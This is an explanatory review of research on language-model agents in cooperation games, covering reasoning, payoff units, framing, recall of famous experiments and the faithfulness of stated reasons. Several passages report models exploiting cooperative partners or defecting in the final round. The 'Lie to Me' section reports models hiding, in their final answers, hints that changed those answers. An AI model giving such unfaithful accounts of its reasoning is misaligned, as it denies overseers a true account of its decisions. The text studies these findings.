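The study also compared chat and reasoning models from four companies, with 100 trials of each game.

| | Public goods: without reasoning → with | Prisoner's dilemma: without reasoning → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

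Only the Claude row compares a single model with its reasoning switched off and on, and cooperation barely fell. In the other rows, the two models may also differ in their training. Similarly, in Affonso's study, extended reasoning changed the cooperation of Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by no more than two percentage points. But the standard versions in that study also wrote out reasons with their choices, so the contrast was smaller than between GPT-4o answering at once and GPT-4o writing 15 steps.

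The competing view is that reasoning models follow incentives more closely, and so cooperate when cooperating benefits them. Cooperating never benefits the player in a single round of either game in the table. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* also ran a ten-round version, but it did not tell the models that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain. Free-riding was the best choice for a player that cared only about its own points in the current round.

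Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points, close to the 4,000 that full cooperation would produce, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. As the rounds went by, o1 contributed more and GPT-4o less.

Reasoning has a different effect when a good reputation is valuable. In the gossip experiments of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on always gave when the future mattered a great deal and never gave when it mattered too little. With reasoning off, it sometimes gave even when the future mattered too little.

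An agent that follows incentives closely can also look cooperative until the end of a game. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns the most points. With the typical payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector, this plan earns 32 points over ten rounds, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when cooperating could only lose it points.

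The evidence best fits the claim that reasoning often makes a model act more on the payoffs the game offers it, which is narrower than the claim that reasoning makes agents selfish. Cooperation then falls if those payoffs favour free-riding, unless the model also gives considerable weight to what others earn.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change the incentives, just as quoting prices in cents instead of dollars does not make anything cheaper. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* to test whether cooperation rates depend on the units.

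In the prompt, two agents are suspects under interrogation. Each chooses Option A or Option B and receives a penalty. The English prompt includes an instruction to minimise this penalty. The table shows the agent's penalty in the original units and in units a hundred times larger.

| | Original units | Units 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (B and B) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Only the agent defects (A against B) | 0 | 0 |
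| Only the agent cooperates (B against A) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Both defect (A and A) | 6 | 0.06 |

In both versions, the agent gets a lower penalty by defecting, whatever its partner does. If the game might continue, the chance of another round needed to make cooperation worthwhile is also the same. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, and a single defection ends cooperation for good. In the original units, permanent cooperation brings an expected penalty of $2/(1-\delta)$, while defecting brings no penalty now and $6\delta/(1-\delta)$ later. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if $2 \le 6\delta$, or $\delta \ge 1/3$. In the larger units, the condition is $0.02 \le 0.06\delta$, which also gives $\delta \ge 1/3$. In the actual experiment, agents knew that the game would last ten rounds, so standard theory predicts defection in both versions.

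Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary numbers. Across ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original penalties, its cooperation rate ranged from 27.4% to 91.0%.

Han and colleagues tested five models, each playing against itself in five languages, over 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. All five models were sensitive to scale, and most of the large changes occurred at the small scales.

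| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Grok has both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of the five models, so a researcher could find it either the least or the most cooperative, depending on the units used.

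Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts told agents to maximise a reward while listing penalties. Han and colleagues copied this error from an earlier study's templates and kept it so that the prompts would match. Differences between languages may therefore reflect the stated goal as well as the language.

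The error also points to a possible problem in the other languages. If an agent mistakes the penalties for rewards, it still faces a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options swapped. Option B earns it more whatever its partner does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but two agents who both choose B get 2 each, while two who both choose A get 6 each. The study would therefore record the agent's selfish choices as cooperation.

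Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". At the small scales, where no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more as selfish agents than as cooperative ones. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as cooperative agents, but Qwen and Grok never did. Qwen's selfish agents cooperated more often than its cooperative ones by 91 percentage points at the small scales and 68 points at the larger ones, which is hard to explain if Qwen understood the penalties.

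Han and colleagues suggest other explanations for the effects of scale, including differences in developers' training and the way models represent fractions. Their checks confirm that they scored the choices correctly, but do not establish that the models understood the dilemma. If Grok misread the penalties, its 91% cooperation rate could mostly reflect selfish play. Asking each agent which option is better for its partner would be a simple test of understanding.

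### Stories, goals and labels

The two studies by Zúñiga Bolívar show how much the description of a game can matter. One version of the prompt described the prisoner's dilemma in game-theory terms, and another disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. The table shows how often a population became entirely aggressive when eight of its 12 agents started out aggressive. If the agents' success had no effect on the outcome, this would happen 67% of the time.

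| Model | Game-theory terms | Real-world story |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45% | 70% |

Replacing the game-theory terms with the story made aggressive outcomes more common for all eight models, raising their average share from 27% to 52%. For seven of the eight, it also raised the earnings of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies earned 51% as much as its cooperative ones with game-theory terms and 82% as much with the story. A designer who tested such agents only on the abstract game would underestimate how well aggressive strategies do in a negotiation.

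Some differences between models persist when the game is reworded. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a narrative, Llama 3.3 70B still sustained cooperation and o1-mini still defected.

Studies also differ in the goal they give their agents, which makes their cooperation rates hard to compare. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately stated no goal, whereas *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* told agents to care only about their own points. An agent that free-rides after being told to maximise its own units is following an instruction, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of its defaults than free-riding without a stated goal. Affonso planned to vary goals and cover stories but did not run these tests at scale.

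The names of the options can affect the results, because models that are nearly indifferent sometimes favour one letter. Affonso therefore drew the names at random from six pairs of letters, such as J and F, and shuffled the order of the options. In Han's study, Option A always meant defecting, so a preference for one letter would look like a preference for defecting or cooperating. The program also recorded a defection whenever it could not interpret an agent's answer after three attempts.

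### What to hold fixed and what to report

A cooperation rate for "LLM agents" in general means little when one model's rate can vary by 64 percentage points with the choice of units. Averaging over models hides such changes. In Han and colleagues' pooled data, cooperation varied by only 15 points across scales, because some models became more cooperative where others became less so. For a comparison between models to be informative, an experimenter should do at least the following:

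- Report the exact model version, the temperature and the reasoning setting, and give results for each model separately.
- Publish the whole prompt, including the stated goal and the number of rounds, and randomise the names and order of the options.
- Repeat the game in at least two units and two wordings, and check that the agents understand the payoffs.
- Give every model the same opponents, and report how often it cooperates after each combination of its own and its opponent's last move. An agent that merely repeats itself can look like a reciprocator if its opponent copies it. In Han's data, all five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's.
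- Count independent games rather than decisions. Ten decisions from one game are closely related. Likewise, 500 evolutionary runs with the same 25 strategies per attitude show precisely how that set performs, but not how a new set from the same model would.

The newest models in these studies include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the studies tested any of the strongest public models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) or the strongest model with downloadable weights (Kimi K3.1 Pro). Cooperation has risen in some model families and fallen in others, so the older results are a poor guide to how the newer models would play.

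## Is this social behaviour, or recall of famous experiments?

An agent that cooperates until its partner defects looks like a person who reciprocates. But thousands of papers and textbooks describe the prisoner's dilemma, and language models have probably read many of them in training. At least four explanations could fit a human-like result:

- Recognition: the model identifies the experiment and reproduces the result it has read about.
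- Hint: something in the prompt points the model towards the result.
- Habit: the model repeats a pattern that is common in its training text, such as splitting things equally.
- Response: the model chooses on the basis of the payoffs and what its partners have done.

Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the experiment.

| | Researcher disguises the game | Researcher changes the payoffs | Partner changes its conduct |
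|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Result weakens or disappears | Model follows the textbook, even if the new payoffs no longer justify it | Model gives the textbook reply, such as tit-for-tat |
| Hint | Result lasts until the researcher deletes the hint | Little change | Little change |
| Habit | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Response | Little change | Choices shift with the incentives | Choices shift with the partner |

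No single test shows whether a model is responding to its partner or recalling a famous experiment. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may also have learned from its training text how to answer a defection, so a sensible reply is consistent with both.

### Do models know which experiment they are in?

The simplest way to check for recall is to ask the models. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the instructions for the naming game, in which groups of agents come to agree on a letter. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a match, which is to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the outcome alone cannot show whether agents developed a convention or copied a published result.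 They doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because its structure stays the same.

Flint Ashery and colleagues, who ran the naming game, found a flaw in this argument. When they asked the models how many others were playing, every model answered that it had a single partner. With one partner, it makes sense to keep using the first letter that works. But if every agent in a group did that, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. The groups did agree, so the agents can't simply have followed the rule the models recited. This defence works for the naming game, which has no known right answer, but not for every game. When Flint Ashery and colleagues informally tested the ultimatum game, most models reported basing their choices on the published literature.

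Recall of human results also can't explain why models often differ from people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) notes that models divide money more equally than human subjects, cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and make choices closer to the theoretical equilibrium in number-guessing games. The models might still be recalling theory or common ideas about fairness.

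Disguising well-known games has revealed less than one might hope about whether models rely on recall. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, a 2026 study, rewrote tic-tac-toe under unfamiliar rules that preserved its structure. Models often worked out that structure anyway, and the study attributes their remaining mistakes to poor reasoning during play, not to faulty recall. A capable model can therefore recognise a disguised game, but can also play an unfamiliar-looking game without having memorised the moves.

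### The PIMMUR principles

The broadest evidence on recognition comes from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), first posted in September 2025 and since revised. It proposes six requirements for simulations that claim to show how people behave in groups, and checks 576 studies from 350 papers against them. The table shows how many studies met each requirement, excluding those that gave too little information to judge.

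| Principle | Requirement | All studies | Strategic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | 85.4% | 80.2% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the result | 46.7% | 45.7% |
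| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% | 17.3% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | 36.1% | 32.3% |

Only 14 studies met all six, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one.

To test whether models are unaware of a simulation's purpose, the researchers gave the original instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was for. The models were right 65.2% of the time. They did best on the games that economists use most, identifying 95% of dictator and ultimatum games and 91% of public goods games. They also identified 84% of conformity studies and 77% of studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust.

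In an earlier pilot, models such as GPT-4o identified 50.8% of experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* takes the increase as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. However, the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the choice of studies may explain some of the increase.

The same six models classified 50.6% of prompts as steering agents unnecessarily. This figure is rough, because the share ranged from 27% to 72% across models and their labels agreed only moderately with those of human judges. The models often flagged personality descriptions that the human judges considered legitimate.

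These percentages show only how often a result could be an artefact, because a model can name an experiment when asked without using that knowledge when it plays. The researchers therefore redesigned five published experiments.

| Experiment | Main change | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33% |
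| Friends and enemies | Agents had to infer relationships from discussion | Share of "balanced" trios fell from 61% to 34% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages drifted from the original faster |
| Herding | Agents had to infer opinions from discussion | Odds of switching answers fell by about a third |
| Growth of a social network | Agents chose friends by talking to them, without seeing friend counts | Little change in the pattern of connections |

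The fake news and telephone experiments show the effect of hints, but the experiment on friends and enemies gives the best evidence that agents recognise what is being tested. It tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that a trio is unbalanced if one person is friends with two people who are enemies. When the prompt stated the relationships outright, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. The researchers then tested changes to the design separately. Hiding the experiment's purpose reduced the share of balanced trios by 26 percentage points, giving agents varied profiles reduced it by 14, and adding interaction alone made almost no difference. In the redesigned version, an agent with two feuding friends typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both.

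The herding test is the most relevant to social learning. In the original experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how many other agents had chosen each option, and could then change its answer. In the new version, it joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they said. Across 2,152 observations, seeing the counts multiplied the odds of switching by 1.54 compared with joining the discussion. For example, if 30% of agents switched after a discussion, about 40% would switch after seeing the counts.

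*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests that the counts made the models recognise a conformity experiment. But a discussion also gives an agent less certain information about what the majority thinks, so an agent that weighs evidence sensibly should follow the majority less often. The redesign changed both how recognisable the experiment was and how clear the majority's view was, so it can't show how much of the original herding came from recognition. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses a cleaner design for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, keeping the payoffs fixed while varying the persona, the wording and the format of the agent's memory.

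### Agents that really do see ratings

Online shops normally show explicit counts, though these would be artificial in a study of dinner-table conformity. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents respond to prices, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, but the size of the response varies greatly between models. The Music Lab replication is a fairly realistic test for a company that deploys such an agent, whether or not the model's training data described the original experiment.

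*The PIMMUR Principles* applies its requirements only to studies that use language-model agents to draw conclusions about people. Studies that only examine how a group of agents behaves are exempt, because such a group need not resemble any human one.

A famous experiment can still mislead the company about its agent's purchases if the agent recognises the experiment and behaves differently when buying printer paper. The company would learn more from a test that resembles the agent's actual work.

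### Do choices change with the stakes and the partners?

An agent that responds to incentives should stop paying for something that no longer has value. Huynh and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the collective-risk game described earlier, in which six players have a probability $p$ of losing everything they kept if they miss their target.

If everyone contributes a fair share of 20 units, each player keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average. The group therefore gains from contributing only when $p$ is above one half, and when $p = 0$ any contribution is wasted. The table shows average contributions per player. In the last three columns, the prompt stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

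| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best for the group* | *0* | *0* | *0* | *0* | *20* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
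| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Contributions hardly changed when a neutral wording removed the game's name and terms such as "disaster". In another test, deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split did not lower any model's contributions. So neither the loaded wording nor the hints can explain most of the giving.

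Habit is a better explanation, at least for the models that kept contributing about 20. Extreme caution might explain contributing to avoid a 10% risk, but not contributing when there is no risk. The habit was not rigid, though, since Claude, Gemini and Qwen contributed far less at zero risk when given a selfish goal. Without a stated goal, these agents may have treated reaching the target as their task. Even with the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk.

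In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified correctly whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the game barely changed. Lack of knowledge therefore does not seem to be the main problem. A model can evidently answer questions about a game correctly without acting on those answers, so its ability to name an experiment proves little about how it plays.

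The agents reacted to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues placed one agent with five scripted players who always contributed the same amount, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%, whereas risk would explain half of the variation for an ideal player.

Some of these reactions made little sense. If the other five players never contribute, the sixth can't reach the target alone and should give nothing. Qwen gave about 30 units in this situation, more than it gave among copies of itself. It gave 12 of those units after failure was certain. The prompt did not show a running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste.

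People and models respond differently to keeping the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation was 56.1% when players kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Three open models (Falcon, Gemma and Qwen) cooperated at high rates in both conditions, and two others (Llama and Phi) cooperated more with shuffled partners. Renaming the options blue and yellow did not remove the models' excess cooperation. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), human groups improved over repeated coordination games, while groups of models usually did not.

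This isn't true of every model and game. In Affonso's tournament, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always matched its opponent's last move. Agents can respond strongly to a partner's last move but only weakly to other incentives.

### How the right average can hide the wrong rule

Phi cooperated with fixed partners at close to the human rate. If the researchers had run only that condition, they might have concluded that Phi was a good stand-in for people. But matching an average is weak evidence of that, because very different rules can produce the same average.

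Suppose $x$ is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, and consider three populations:

- Followers cooperate with probability $0.2 + 0.5x$.
- Indifferent players cooperate with probability 0.4, whatever others do.
- Contrarians cooperate with probability $0.6 - 0.5x$.

All three populations settle at 40% cooperation. Now replace a fifth of the players with people who always cooperate. Among followers, overall cooperation must satisfy

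$$x = 0.2 + 0.8\,(0.2 + 0.5x),$$

which gives $x = 0.6$. The remaining followers now cooperate 50% of the time. Indifferent players stay at 40%, and contrarians fall to about 36%. A policy of recruiting committed cooperators would therefore help in the first population and partly backfire in the third, although the averages had been identical beforehand.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, from June 2026, found this kind of mismatch in real data. It used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the connections changed every round. The prompts called the two options GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise.

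The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the grid and chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to the human level. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
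| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages for people and agents differ by four to nine percentage points, and even this moderate agreement is partly because the researchers picked the best of nine models. The spread between individuals is a fairer test, because the researchers did not choose the model for how well it matched that spread. People varied much more than agents in three of the four conditions.

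The study also found that agents and people differed in how often they cooperated given what their neighbours had just done. On the fixed grid, the rates for agents that had cooperated in the previous round differed from the human rates by about 40 percentage points. Among agents that had defected, cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect to the one they had on people.

Some human participants may have played at random, so the researchers also replaced 20% of the agents with random players. This cut the error from 40 points to about 26. Adding noise can therefore bring a population's behaviour closer to that of humans without making its agents follow the rules humans use.

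### Do the stated reasons show the cause?

An agent's written reasoning might show why it cooperated, even if outcomes can't. In their 2024 revision, Leng and Yuan tested whether the values a model mentioned, such as fairness or self-interest, predicted its choice. A program given these values and the payoffs predicted the choice correctly at least 80% of the time in 26 of 32 combinations of model and experiment. Their table shows accuracy above 90% in only nine of the 32, although they write that it exceeds 90% in most cases.

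This shows an association between reasons and choices, though its strength is unclear. The program also had access to the payoffs, which may predict many choices without the stated values.

Leng and Yuan address that problem with a regression that compares answers to the same prompt. In the dictator game, GPT models were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose the generous option when their answers mentioned the total payoff, and 15 to 25 points less likely when their answers mentioned self-interest. Leng and Yuan call this relationship causal because only the random choice of words differs between answers to the same prompt.

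But that randomness affects the whole answer. The first sentence might happen to favour the generous option, and a later sentence about fairness might only justify it. The mention of fairness would then predict the choice without having caused it. To establish the cause, a researcher would have to add or remove the sentence about fairness and let the model continue from there.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with others, which matters for experiments on social influence. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so researchers who see only the final explanation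 may miss most of them.

Even a relevant sentence in a model's reasoning may have had no effect on its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual reasoning steps as small Qwen3 models solved maths problems. They restarted the model 50 times from before and after each step and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one case, a sentence about a possible mistake raised this rate from about 52% to 94%, while a similar-looking earlier sentence changed nothing. Other language models that read the reasoning were only partly able to identify the important steps.

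The same approach could show whether a sentence about fairness changes an agent's choice in a dictator game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) applies a related method to the prisoner's dilemma. After each sentence of reasoning, it estimates what the model believes about its opponent and how likely the model is to defect. In one example, the chance of defecting rose steeply once the model had concluded that its opponent always cooperated, which looks like an exploitative response to the opponent.

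A model's stated reasons may be reliable for some motives but not others. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GLM 5.3 behaved differently when its actions were public, and most of the difference came from answers that mentioned reputation or a similar motive. It also treated one partner noticeably differently from the others, but its reasoning did not clearly connect this to the relevant fact about that partner. The paper recommends comparing choices across conditions as well as reading the reasons, especially for closed models that show only summaries of their reasoning.

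### Testing the mechanism

Another approach is to remove possible causes of cooperation one by one, as Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) did for social norms in *Behavior is Not Enough*. They follow a definition in which a norm requires both shared behaviour and shared expectations, meaning that people believe that others do something and that they ought to do it.

In their experiment, 12 agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent how much others typically contributed and how much one should contribute. In some versions, agents could talk before deciding. In others, they rated one another, and agents with good ratings had more say in who joined their group.

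Agents that contributed less than their group got worse ratings and weaker connections, but the ratings barely changed how much they gave afterwards. Discussion affected their contributions much more. Agents' views of what one ought to contribute also predicted how they changed their contributions in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but not in GPT-4o mini.

Just asking the agents about their expectations raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of 10. The agents saw their own answers in the next round, so the questions influenced their behaviour as well as measuring their expectations. The prompt also told them that they could adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group", so the link between expectations and contributions may partly reflect a hint of the kind that *The PIMMUR Principles* warns about. All four models are small and date from 2024.

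Norms that a model can't have read about are a stricter test. *NormGym* (2026) placed agents in communities whose unfamiliar rules they had to infer from experience. The agents learned from their own violations but not from watching others break or follow the rules, and training hardly improved this. So agents that follow a visible majority in a familiar experiment may still fail to learn an unfamiliar norm by watching others.
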